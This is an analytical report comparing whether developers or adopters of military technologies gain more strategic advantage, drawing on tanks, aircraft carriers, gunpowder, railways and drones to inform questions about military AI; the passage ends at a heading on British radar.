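# Which actors gain most strategic advantage from military AI: developers or adopters

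## What does it mean to develop a military technology, adopt it and gain from it?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use by armed forces of computer systems that learn from data and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A few companies and governments build the most capable systems, and many more armed forces license, copy or download them. Scholars of war have long asked whether new military technologies, such as gunpowder, railways and warships, do more to strengthen their developers or others who adopt them. Military AI raises a version of this question.

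In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) reads several decades of research as showing that a new technology shifts power between states mainly through how governments and armed forces choose to use it, and much less through its technical qualities. His view differs from that of Vladimir Putin, whom he quotes as saying in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

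In this report, a developer is the state, company or armed force that first creates a working form of a technology. An adopter puts a technology to military use, whether or not it was also the developer.

### Invention, fielding and effective use

The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door. Inventing it opens the door, but someone must still decide to walk through. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI risk scenarios, concludes from this comparison that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt and use it. Horowitz and his colleague Shira Pindyck distinguish three stages in their 2022 article on the meaning of military innovation. The blog essay *Defining Military Innovation*, by ahmedoglu, summarises these as invention, incubation (trying the idea out and refining it) and implementation across an organisation.

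To compare developers with adopters, it helps to separate three dates: when someone has a working version of a technology, when an armed force first fields it (gets it to its units), and when that force uses it well. The first two can be far apart. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, Microsoft took 18 months to make it available in the cloud service that holds US top-secret data, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

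In a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. He treated effective use as a separate task, writing that an "AI-first" force has to redesign its workflows, tactics and operational concepts as if AI had been available when they were first designed. The memorandum sets no 30-day deadline for that work, but Hegseth asked for quarterly progress reports.

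Horowitz's distinction between a technology and a military innovation applies to this last step. He defines a military innovation as a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights, made to turn its capabilities into power more effectively. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Prussia had not invented the railway, but its new way of fighting was a military innovation. Horowitz makes the same point about the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented and the United States and Japan put to better use.

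The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich had reached much the same position in 1994. In *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, he counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. He argued that each required a combination of new technology, new military systems, new operational ideas and organisational change.

Horowitz and Pindyck's definition of military innovation, quoted in Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy*, covers changes in the conduct of warfare "designed to increase" a force's ability to generate power. Because the definition depends on intent, an innovation can fail, and an army can innovate and still lose. Horowitz judged in 2018 that no use of AI yet counted as a military innovation.

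### Who counts as the developer

One actor can both develop a military technology and adopt it. Britain designed and built HMS *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship, and the Royal Navy operated it. With AI, the developer and the adopter are usually different actors. The US Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts advising the Pentagon, observed that for the first time in recent history neither the Pentagon nor its usual contractors control advances in computing and AI, or have favoured access to them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), which cites the board, contrasts this with stealth, nuclear power and satellite positioning, where the Pentagon was typically the only or the main customer.

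Armies have long borrowed from civilian industry. Krepinevich traces early cannon to the method for casting church bells, and the railway and the telegraph also began as civilian technologies. The board described a narrower and more recent change, the loss of privileged access.

The US armed forces now adopt companies' AI products on a large scale. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered data platform made by the US software company Palantir, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licensing of the system on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Personnel can also use a government version of Google's Gemini through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon web portal described in Air University's *War Department SWAT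 Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were added in August. These reports show how widely the military has fielded the tools, but not whether the tools help personnel fight better.

Whether an actor counts as a developer or an adopter depends on whether the comparison is between states, companies or armed forces. The United States is the developer of Gemini when compared with a foreign rival, because Google is an American company, but the Pentagon is an adopter when compared with Google. If American forces then did well with Gemini, the result could correctly be described as a win for the developer (the country) or for the adopter (the armed force). Any claim about who gains therefore has to specify which kind of actor it concerns.

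The term "military AI" needs the same care. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the label lumps together systems with little in common. Some systems help staff to analyse and plan. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and other data and takes questions in plain English, and large language models, which generate text, can draft briefings and reports. Tucker (2026) covers a more ambitious tool of this kind in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Autonomous guidance systems range from a module by the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, meant to keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the operator's link, to aircraft that plan and fly their own missions. Cyber tools find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks, or help to close one's own. AI is also used in maintenance and supply. These systems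 differ in what they cost to copy and how much retraining they require, so the balance between developer and adopter may not be the same for all of them.

### Measuring strategic advantage

Strategic advantage is a gain relative to rivals in the ability to win wars, deter or coerce. Both its size and its duration matter. Horowitz's example of the machine gun shows why the gain has to be relative. The gun helped the attacker when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it was just as deadly but gave neither an edge, and it helped to create the trench stalemate of the First World War.

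Battlefield results, such as ground taken, losses on each side and battles won, are the most direct measure of gain. But it is hard to tell how much of a victory is due to the technology, since training, numbers and the enemy's mistakes also affect the outcome. These results also exist only where there has been fighting. Krepinevich notes that navies moved from wood and sail to steel and turbines without waiting for a war to show that the change was worthwhile. A weapon that deters an attack also produces no battlefield results, even though its owner has gained from it.

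A second measure is how long the lead lasts. In *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Lin-Greenberg summarizes Horowitz's hypothesis that first movers gain relative power in proportion to how long they hold a monopoly over a major military innovation, where "major" means relevant to the leading armed forces. The monopoly is over the new way of fighting, so being the only one with the hardware for five years but using it badly would not qualify. "First-mover advantage" is therefore an ambiguous term, since the first to develop a technology, the first to field it and the first to use it well may be three different parties.

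The length of a lead can also be a misleading measure of its value, because a short lead that coincides with a war can be worth more than a long one in peacetime. Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, and by 1910 German shipbuilding had partly offset the advantage, but the two countries did not fight in those four years. Napoleon's rivals needed at least a decade before they could compete with his army, and he used the time to fight them. Krepinevich finds no prolonged monopolies in the last two centuries of military revolutions, but he finds that brief ones were often decisive in war.

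The remaining measure is political outcome, or whether the state got what it sought by force or threat. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but Carthage lost the war. After the battle, his lieutenant Maharbal told him that he knew how to win a victory but not how to use one. Betz and Stanford-Tuck (2019) retell the story in *Teaching Your Enemy to Win*, an essay on the Western campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also cite the historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, who held that commanders can correct tactical and operational errors, while "political and strategic mistakes live forever".

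Betz and Stanford-Tuck argue that the West's failures in these wars were military as well as political. They say Western forces arrived in Afghanistan with superior capability but too few troops and no clear aim, and the Taliban then learned how they operated over years of small firefights. This makes the case hard to use as evidence about technology, because a bad policy can waste any weapon, and a poor political result does not show that the weapon gave no advantage. Political outcome is the measure of gain that matters most to a state, but it is also the one least connected to who invented the technology.

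### A simple timing model

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice from its first users to others. Horowitz argues that the first country to implement a technology keeps its advantage when diffusion is slow, but gains less from being first when rivals can adopt quickly. The arithmetic below adds the time that armed forces need to learn, and is this report's own illustration, not an established result.

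The diffusion lag is the time between one party having a capability and a rival having an equivalent. Absorption time is the time an armed force needs, once it has a capability, to use it well. Then:

developer's period of sole effective use = diffusion lag + rival's absorption time − developer's absorption time

The developer uses the capability well once its absorption time has passed, counting from the date it first has the capability. The rival uses it well after the lag plus its own absorption time, counting from the same date. The formula gives the gap between the dates when each side uses the capability well.

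In one invented case, the developer is 36 months ahead and each side needs 24 months to absorb the technology, so the developer has 36 + 24 − 24 = 36 months of sole use. In another, the developer is only 4 months ahead and still needs 24 months to absorb the technology, while the rival needs 12. The result is 4 + 12 − 24 = −8, which means the rival uses the technology well eight months before the developer does.

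| Months after the developer first has the capability | Long lag | Short lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has an equivalent | 36 | 4 |
| Developer uses it well | 24 | 24 |
| Rival uses it well | 60 | 16 |
| Developer's period of sole effective use | 36 | −8 |

When both sides absorb the technology at the same speed, the lead equals the lag. A long lag allows the developer to absorb the technology slowly and still have a lead. A lag of four months leaves little room for delay, and the developer in the second case would have had to absorb the technology in under 16 months to spend any time as its only user. It is plausible that the rival would learn faster. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains the spread of innovations by the money and organisational change they require, and Lin-Greenberg lists lower barriers for late adopters among its hypotheses.

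If the developer is a company, the lag should be measured from when its own country's armed force receives the technology. An 18-month wait, like the one for GPT-4, would cut both the 36-month lag in the first case and the period of sole effective use to 18 months.

The model includes only dates, so it omits much of what decides wars. One omission is how widely a force uses a technology. Breech-loading rifles existed in 1861, but Union infantry did not have them in general use, and a Confederate general reportedly thought that the war would have ended within a year if they had. The model also omits differences in quality between technologies counted as "equivalent". Horowitz points out that AI in the field may need protection against hacking, spoofing and electronic warfare that civilian versions lack, so two forces with the same commercial AI model could end up with unequal weapons.

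A rival can reduce the advantage a technology gives without adopting it. In the sixteenth century, engineers countered siege artillery with low, thick-walled fortresses, and capturing a stronghold once again took months or years.

Industrial capacity also affects who gains from a technology. France launched the first high-speed steam-powered ship of the line in 1851 and began building the first seagoing ironclad fleet later that decade. Britain matched and then exceeded the French effort because it had the stronger economy and could concentrate its money on ships. France could not do so because it also had land borders to defend.

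## Why did other countries make more of Britain's tanks and aircraft carriers?

Britain was a latecomer to steam warships but overtook France. It developed the tank and the aircraft carrier, but Germany, Japan and the United States are usually thought to have made better use of them. People cite these two cases more than any others to argue that adopters gain most, and writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have used the tank as an analogy. "Developer" here means a country, and the tank had two, since France built its own at almost the same time.

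### The tank, 1916 to 1940

The British army first sent tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had about 50, and many broke down before reaching the German lines. By the summer of 1918 the Allies had hundreds, while Germany had built only about 20. At Amiens on 8 August 1918, British and Commonwealth infantry with tanks and aircraft advanced up to eight miles in a day. The Allies could not repeat this because they still lost tanks too quickly to breakdowns and enemy guns, as Gardner (2018) explains in *Military Lessons of the First World War*. He credits the victory mainly to infantry who advanced in short steps behind very heavy artillery fire.

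Britain stayed ahead for another decade. By 1923 it had a medium tank that could reach 20 miles per hour, and in 1927 the army formed the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade. Two officers, J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, publicised the idea that fast tank forces could paralyse an enemy by striking its headquarters and supply lines.

Both the machines and the ideas spread quickly. The arms firm Vickers sold the Soviet Union, Poland and others a six-ton tank that the British army had declined to buy. Soviet factories built more than 10,000 of their own version, the T-26. By the early 1930s Soviet officers could read Fuller and Liddell Hart in Russian, but Gardner stresses that they did not simply copy the two men's ideas. Mikhail Tukhachevsky thought that shock alone would not defeat an army and planned waves of attacks by infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft together. Stalin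 had him shot in 1937 along with many other officers, and the Red Army entered the Second World War with a doctrine that few of its commanders understood.

Germany had the least equipment to learn on. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, set up 57 committees to study the lessons of the war. German officers also followed the British manoeuvres, so Germany in effect got the results of Britain's experiments without paying for them. The officers held joint exercises with the Red Army too, and by 1929 they were training to use tank formations. Much of this training used dummy tanks.

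The resulting doctrine drew a good deal from the tactics of 1918, when German assault infantry bypassed strongpoints and pushed into the rear. A panzer (armoured) division combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, all trained to fight together. If enemy tanks attacked, German tanks were supposed to fall back and draw them onto hidden anti-tank guns.

Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. By early June the British army was leaving by sea, and on 22 June France signed an armistice. Germany won with fewer tanks, roughly 2,400 against some 4,000 on the Allied side, and more than half of its tanks were light models. The French Char B1 and the British Matilda had armour at least 60 millimetres thick, about twice the thickest on a German tank. Most German soldiers walked, and horses pulled much of their equipment. Germany's advantage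 came from concentrating its tanks in ten panzer divisions with radios and supporting arms, and from junior officers who could act on their own initiative. French doctrine, called the "methodical battle", kept movement under tight central control and gave junior officers little of that freedom.

In this campaign, an adopter clearly defeated both developers. The campaign is weaker evidence about British tank doctrine, because British armour played only a small and late part.

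### Did Britain change too little or too much?

In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues that innovation can make an armed force worse at fighting. He argues that the danger is greatest when a state's commitments exceed its resources, because it then cuts existing capabilities before it has good evidence that the new ones work. This is almost the reverse of the traditional account, which Liddell Hart did much to spread, that conservative British generals ignored a few far-sighted tank officers.

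Kuo's earlier conference paper, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), makes the case in detail by comparing the British and German armies between 1919 and 1939 and then looking at how they fought each other in North Africa. Kuo expects innovation to be harmful when commitments grow while resources shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers then propose radical changes, interpret the evidence too optimistically and rush the result into service.

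The British army fits the first part of this description well. It shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice, while the empire it had to police grew to a quarter of the world's land. From 1919 the government told the armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Tank advocates proposed a solution, claiming that one new division could do the work of four or more existing ones.

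The army's own exercises gave it reasons to doubt mechanised forces. In 1927 the experimental force failed to take high ground because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The following year the same division, with some reinforcement, fought the experimental force to a stalemate. Liddell Hart nevertheless concluded that the 1927 season had shown a mechanised force could strike freely. Umpires used flags to represent anti-tank guns in exercises, and he later dismissed these as "cheap to provide and easy to wave".

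A further trial in 1934 ended up turning the army away from combining tanks with other arms. Colonel George Lindsay commanded a tank brigade with infantry and artillery, a force closer to the later German model than anything Britain had tried. It had three days to break through and destroy an enemy's supply and command centres, but ordinary infantry with some motor vehicles got behind it, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and defeated it. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, and the army moved towards the brigades almost entirely of tanks that his rival Percy Hobart preferred. The last armoured division designed before the war had one infantry battalion, compared with the four that later became standard.

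Kuo chose North Africa as his test because Britain's advantages there should have led to victory. Britain began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than the Axis forces. Its equipment, except for anti-tank guns, was at least as good as theirs, and the open desert suited fast tanks. His analysis runs from February 1941, when German armour began to arrive, to November 1942, when American landings complicated the comparison.

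From March 1941 to June 1942 the British mostly lost. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed. A third, Operation Crusader, succeeded with overwhelming numbers, but the British lost many tanks, and the Germans captured Tobruk the following June. British tanks repeatedly charged screens of anti-tank guns that artillery could have suppressed. British artillery and infantry were usually in the rear and had little practice working with the tanks. The infantry also suffered, because it relied on tanks for protection that often did not come.

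The army then brought back methods from the First World War. In July 1942, at the First Battle of El Alamein, concentrated artillery fire helped to stop Erwin Rommel's advance. In October, after almost two months of reorganisation and rehearsal, General Bernard Montgomery attacked with infantry moving behind artillery barrages. He had predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days with about 13,000 casualties, and it lasted 12 days and there were 13,110 casualties.

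This timing is Kuo's best evidence. Rommel led the Axis forces for most of the period, so his skill cannot explain why British results improved. But Rommel's supply lines had become very long by July, and by October the British had American Sherman tanks and many more modern anti-tank guns, which could also explain the improvement. The German half of the comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Kuo says it illustrates his theory without directly testing it. The theory does not predict whether an army under milder pressure will innovate well. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds American cases from the early Cold War, so the general argument does not depend on tanks alone.

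Gardner's account of the British army is hard to reconcile with Kuo's. Gardner writes that colonial duties and cost deterred the army from embracing massed armour, and that officers concluded tanks should work with infantry and artillery. The accounts are partly compatible, because the army could endorse cooperation in principle while its armoured divisions contained few troops who had practised it. On either account, Britain entered the war without a permanent formation in which tank crews, infantry and gunners had learned to fight together. Germany already had several, and by May 1940 it had ten.

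If Kuo is right, Britain's trouble came from overstretch and poor testing, and a country that adopted someone else's tank could have had the same problems. The case then shows only that a developer can waste its lead, not that developers tend to.

### The aircraft carrier, 1917 to 1945

Britain's lead in carriers was larger than its lead in tanks. In July 1918 aircraft from HMS *Furious*, a converted warship, bombed a German airship base. Two months later the navy commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. Britain shared its knowledge with the United States and Japan. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) reports that the United States received the design of Britain's first purpose-built carrier in late 1917. In 1921 a British mission began to train Japanese naval aviators. Both countries had a carrier by the end of 1922.

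The Royal Navy first adopted aircraft as scouts. It wanted them to find the enemy fleet and then report where shells were landing, so that battleships could shoot accurately at long range. Van Tol thinks this idea was so clear that it left little room for alternatives. Tritten (1994), in *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy*, finds the same thinking at the start of the Second World War. When German aircraft attacked the carrier *Ark Royal*, its crew followed existing doctrine and kept the fighters below deck so that the ship's guns could fire freely.

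The Royal Air Force, founded in April 1918, took over the navy's aircraft and most of its aviators. Promotion in the new service depended on belief in strategic bombing. No naval officer commanded even a flight, a small unit of aircraft, in the naval air arm until 1927. The navy regained full control of the air arm only in 1939, and by then it had few senior officers with long experience of flying.

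American naval aviators stayed in the navy and could expect promotion. A law required carrier captains to be aviators, and Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until he died in 1933. War games at the Naval War College suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once, and that its main target should be the enemy's carriers. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run some of these games, took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* in 1925 and worked out how to launch and land aircraft faster. Within a few years *Langley* was carrying about 40 aircraft, up from about a dozen.

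The difference remained when war came. HMS *Illustrious*, completed in 1940, was designed for 36 aircraft. The similarly sized American *Yorktown* class carried more than 70, and Japan's main carriers held between about 55 and 75. The British navy gave up aircraft for an armoured flight deck and hangar because it expected to fight within range of enemy airfields in the Mediterranean. The Royal Air Force had also opposed larger air groups, which would have taken aircraft from its other work.

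Japan was the first to mass its carriers. In April 1941 it placed them under a single command, the First Air Fleet, and in December six of them launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

The United States was slower to change than its reputation suggests. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier *Saratoga* made a surprise attack on the Panama Canal, and a 1932 exercise in which aircraft from *Lexington* staged a mock raid on Pearl Harbor. Official reports on both focused on operational shortcomings. The navy had seven carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but its doctrine still centred on battleships. The attack forced it to rely on carriers before it had decided how several of them should fight together.

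The US Navy learned through heavy losses. Japan sank four American carriers during 1942, two of them in the campaign for Guadalcanal, where ships often operated singly or in loose pairs and fighter control was unreliable. The Pacific Fleet issued new common doctrine in mid-1943. By early 1944 several carriers could operate as one force, sharing radar information and keeping a steady flow of aircraft over the target. Van Tol also dates the mature independent strike force to 1944, more than two decades after *Langley* entered service.

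Japan lost its lead in the same years. It had started with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, but it could not train replacement pilots quickly. Historians disagree about why it lost four carriers at Midway in June 1942. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, credits better American doctrine once the fighting began, while Jones credits bold decisions, luck and a good deal of improvisation. Their disagreement affects how early one can say that the Americans were using carriers well.

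### Why Britain fell behind

*Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) compares Britain, Japan and the United States, which in 1919 all had to fit new technology into their navies while budgets fell and arms treaties limited what they could build. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), by the historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, makes a similar comparison across seven powers, covering tanks, carriers, bombing, submarines, radar and amphibious landings. The powers' armies and navies closely resembled one another in 1914 but no longer did by 1939. Access to technology cannot explain much of that difference, since most of the powers could get it.

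Lack of money may be one reason other countries made more of Britain's tanks and aircraft carriers. *An Assessment of British Transformation in the Interwar Years* (Ruecking, 2018) reports that army funding fell by 95 percent between 1918 and 1923, and naval funding by 85 percent. Some of this drop was due to the end of the war, but in 1937 Britain still spent less than 6 percent of its national income on defence, compared with 23 percent in Germany and 28 percent in Japan. The navy also could not afford to replace its early carriers, which were built before anyone knew what sustained flying at sea required. Their design limited the aircraft they could carry, which in turn limited the navy's ideas about how to use carriers.

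Being early with carriers was a disadvantage, which the United States avoided partly by luck. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 stopped it from finishing two huge battlecruisers, so it converted them into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were large enough for ambitious experiments. In 1927 an official board recommended five small carriers of a type that proved unsatisfactory. If the navy had bought all five, it might have been stuck with poor ships too.

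Budgets explain less about doctrine. War games were cheap, and the Americans used them when they lacked ships to experiment with. Germany had almost no tanks until the mid-1930s, yet it developed a better way of using them than Britain did. By August 1939, British factories were producing more tanks each month than German factories were.

Others point to geography. *Passing the Baton*, an essay on carriers in the Asian theatre, argues that the region's features did much to make the carrier prominent there. Fleets in the Pacific had to fight far from friendly airfields, whereas land-based aircraft could reach much of the fighting in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, so an armoured carrier with fewer aircraft was a reasonable choice for those waters. But Britain also planned to send a fleet to Singapore if Japan attacked, so its navy shared some of the American navy's reasons to think about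 war in the Pacific.

Strategic needs matter more in the case of the tank. Germany expected to fight France and Poland on land. Britain had to patrol colonies, where large tank formations were of limited use, and its politicians hoped never to send another large army to the continent. An army that prepares sensibly for its assigned tasks can still be badly prepared for a different war.

Organisation is the most common explanation for why Britain fell behind with the carrier, and van Tol makes a strong case that Royal Air Force control did serious damage. It deprived the navy of aircraft and of the people who might have argued for using them differently. Neither the United States nor Japan had a separate air force to cause the same problem. British naval aviators plainly had too little influence, but if Kuo is right, British tank enthusiasts had too much influence over the armoured division,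 so the two cases don't support a simple rule that innovators need more power.

A more persuasive common factor is how each force used evidence. The American navy used the results of war games to plan exercises and design ships, and used the results of exercises to improve the games, though it was sometimes slow to accept what it found, as in 1929 and 1932. The British army ran exercises that pointed to a problem, then explained the results away. The Royal Navy had no comparable system for testing alternatives. These were failures of particular services, since in the same years and with the same national finances Britain built the radar-based air defence system that helped it to survive in 1940. Under Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, we should expect such differences within a country as well as between countries.

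### How the answer changes with the date and the yardstick

British carriers achieved more than is usually recognised. On the night of 11 November 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, 21 obsolete biplanes from *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto. They put half of its battleships out of action for the loss of two aircraft. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan, carrier aircraft damaged an Italian battleship and crippled a heavy cruiser, which let British battleships catch and destroy Italian cruisers that night. In 1945, armoured decks meant that British carriers could resume operations within hours of a kamikaze strike (a deliberate crash by a Japanese pilot), whereas American carriers often could not.

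The leading user of each weapon therefore depends on when one looks.

| Date | Tanks | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1918 | Britain and France | Britain |
| November 1940 | Germany, after defeating France | Britain, after Taranto |
| December 1941 | Germany, though its advance on Moscow had failed | Japan, after Pearl Harbor |
| November 1942 | Britain in North Africa; the Soviet Union encircling a German army at Stalingrad | The United States, with Japan's carrier force badly reduced |
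| 1945 | The Allies, above all the Soviet Union and the United States | The United States |

The definition of effective use matters as much as the date. Britain had *Argus* in 1918, and Japan had its own carrier four years later. If effective use means a successful raid on a fleet in harbour, Britain achieved it in 1940, after 22 years, and Japan in 1941, after 19. The timing formula then gives Britain 4 + 19 − 22 = 1 year of sole effective use. If effective use means a group of carriers fighting as the main striking force, Japan's date is still 1941, but Britain achieved it only in 1945, after 27 years. The formula then gives 4 + 19 − 27 = −4 years, which means Japan was four years ahead of Britain.

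By then Britain had become an adopter itself. According to Tritten, the Royal Navy began adopting American carrier doctrine when HMS *Victorious* went to the Pacific in 1943. In 1945 four British carriers fought near Okinawa and Japan using American methods, but they had too few supply ships to stay in action as long as the Americans. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles recount in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* that after the war the Royal Navy developed the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid before the US Navy did. The Americans adopted all three inventions, which made it practical to operate fast jets from carriers.

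Germany also designed its own tanks, and the United States its own carriers, so neither adopter was simply using a finished British product. *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)*, from the US Navy's history office, calls the *Yorktown* class arguably the best-designed carriers in any navy up to that time. By 1942, then, part of the American advantage was technical. Having the first working carrier did not give Britain a lasting lead in building them.

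The adopters' political outcomes were more mixed than their battlefield success. Germany and Japan won the victories that made them the standard examples of adopters who gained, but they lost the war completely. The Soviet Union and the United States were also adopters, and they won, but their size makes it difficult to say how much they owed to doctrine. By 1944 Admiral Chester Nimitz commanded seventeen fleet carriers and more than 800 other vessels, according to *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* (2012), a chapter from Murray and Millett's study. Japan could not have matched that fleet however well it used its own. Britain also won, but by the end of the war it had lost its place as the leading naval power to the United States.

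## Does the pattern hold for other weapons?

Tanks and aircraft carriers are both British cases from one generation, and people remember them because Britain lost its lead. Gunpowder, the railway and armed drones also seem to have benefited countries that did not develop them. But developers benefited from British radar in 1940, the American atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the stealth aircraft and precision weapons that the United States used against Iraq in 1991. In these six cases, "developer" means a country.

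### Gunpowder

The Chinese were experimenting with gunpowder as a weapon by the tenth century, and Europeans adopted it only in the 1300s. Yet by the first Opium War, which began in 1839, British guns were far better than Chinese ones. A Reed College article on historian Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* dates Europe's clear lead from about 1750. By then, Europeans had been making and improving their own guns for about four centuries.

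Andrade attributes China's decline to its fighting less often than Europe did, whereas historians used to blame an inward-looking imperial culture. According to the South China Morning Post's review of the book, Chinese wars became much rarer and less intense after 1424, while Europeans kept fighting one another almost without a break. China caught up after clashes with the Portuguese in the 1520s, when its commanders adopted European guns, and the two sides stayed roughly level until the early 1700s. A second long peace, from about 1760 to 1839, left Chinese armies out of practice when the British arrived.

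The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks competition alone cannot explain why Europeans pushed gunpowder technology further than anyone else, since others also had rivals. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he explains their lead by modeling war as a tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory or glory. Armies in the model learn by doing, so guns improve faster when rulers spend more on fighting with them.

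In the simplest version of the model, a ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the two sides' total military effort. If the prize is worth P, and a unit of effort costs the two rulers c₁ and c₂, then:

total effort = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

The costs are largely political because they depend on how easily a ruler can raise taxes and men. In an invented example, two rulers compete for a prize worth 100. If effort costs each ruler 1 per unit, they put in 50 units in total, and each can expect a net gain of 25. If effort costs the weaker ruler 3 per unit, the total falls to 25 units and his expected net gain falls to about 6. If going to war also costs each side a fixed 10, the weaker ruler stays out, so there is no war for either army to learn from.

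European rulers were fairly evenly matched and could tax heavily, so they kept fighting expensive wars. China was much larger than most of its neighbours and taxed lightly. Its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, and early guns were of limited use against them. It also had less reason to spend on a navy.

The two explanations overlap, but eighteenth-century India fits Hoffman's better. Indian rulers fought constantly, bought European guns and hired European officers, yet most improvements came from Europe. Andrade's account better explains why China recovered after 1522. Who had gunpowder first matters little in either explanation. Gunpowder is also an odd example of adoption, because by 1750 Europeans had themselves developed nearly all the guns they were using.

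### Railways, rifles and the telegraph

Prussia used the railway well partly because it had planned how to use it in peacetime. Its general staff, a permanent body of planning officers under Helmuth von Moltke, drew up timetables for moving the army. When war with Austria came in 1866, Prussia could bring troops to the frontier on five railway lines, while Austria had one. Moltke directed several armies by telegraph and had them converge on the Austrians at Königgrätz on 3 July. Each side had more than 200,000 men. Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000, many of them captured, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

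The technology worked less smoothly than this account suggests. Supplies piled up at the railheads because wagons could not carry them forward fast enough. On the night before the battle, a horseman took the crucial order to the army that would arrive on the Austrian flank.

France had a similar opportunity but used it less well. In 1859 it quickly moved more than 100,000 men towards Italy by rail, but it had not planned how to supply them, and many arrived without enough food, ammunition or medical supplies.

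Prussia was also a developer. In 1841 it adopted the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle designed by the Prussian gunsmith Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse. A soldier could fire it four or five times a minute while lying down. The Austrian muzzle-loader had a longer range, but soldiers could fire it only about twice a minute and usually had to stand to reload. So Prussia won in 1866 partly because it used its own invention well.

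Prussia beat France in 1870 partly through better organisation, even though it no longer had the better rifle. France had the Chassepot, a breech-loader with roughly twice the range of the needle gun. But the German states moved more than 400,000 men to the frontier in less than three weeks, while French units and their reservists criss-crossed the country in confusion. Better German artillery, made of steel and loaded from the breech, also contributed to the victory.

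### Armed drones in 2020

Israel used scout and decoy drones against Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982. The United States first fired a missile in combat from a Predator drone in 2001, and for most of the next two decades it used armed drones against insurgents who had almost no means of shooting them down.

Azerbaijan used drones against a regular army when it fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Turkey had sold it the Bayraktar TB2, a missile-carrying drone, and Israel had sold it loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Azerbaijan also turned old An-2 biplanes into remotely controlled decoys. When Armenian air-defence crews switched on their radars or fired, they revealed their positions, and drones and artillery could attack them. Azerbaijan then used drones to hunt tanks, guns and supply trucks.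 It recovered much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

Azerbaijan used other countries' technology impressively, but it also had other advantages. It spent more than three times as much on its armed forces as Armenia did, and Turkey gave it substantial help. Many of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet systems that struggled to track small, slow aircraft. Infantry, much of it on foot, effectively ended the war by capturing the hilltop town of Shusha.

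Sickler (2021), in *The Technology Triad*, compares armed drones in the United States, Russia, Israel and Azerbaijan. He explains military innovation by how equipment, doctrine and "martial knowledge" (his term for what a force believes to be true about war) affect one another. This fits the contrast between American forces, which mostly used armed drones to watch and kill individuals, and Azerbaijan, which used them to break through a defended front.

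Whether the case counts against the developers depends on what we mean by gaining more. Azerbaijan gained relative to Armenia, but Israel was paid for its drones and did not become weaker against any of its own rivals, and the United States had already used its aircraft for nearly twenty years. Later wars involving Ukraine and Iran are a harder test for the developers, because the drones used in them can threaten the developers or their allies.

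### British radar in 1940

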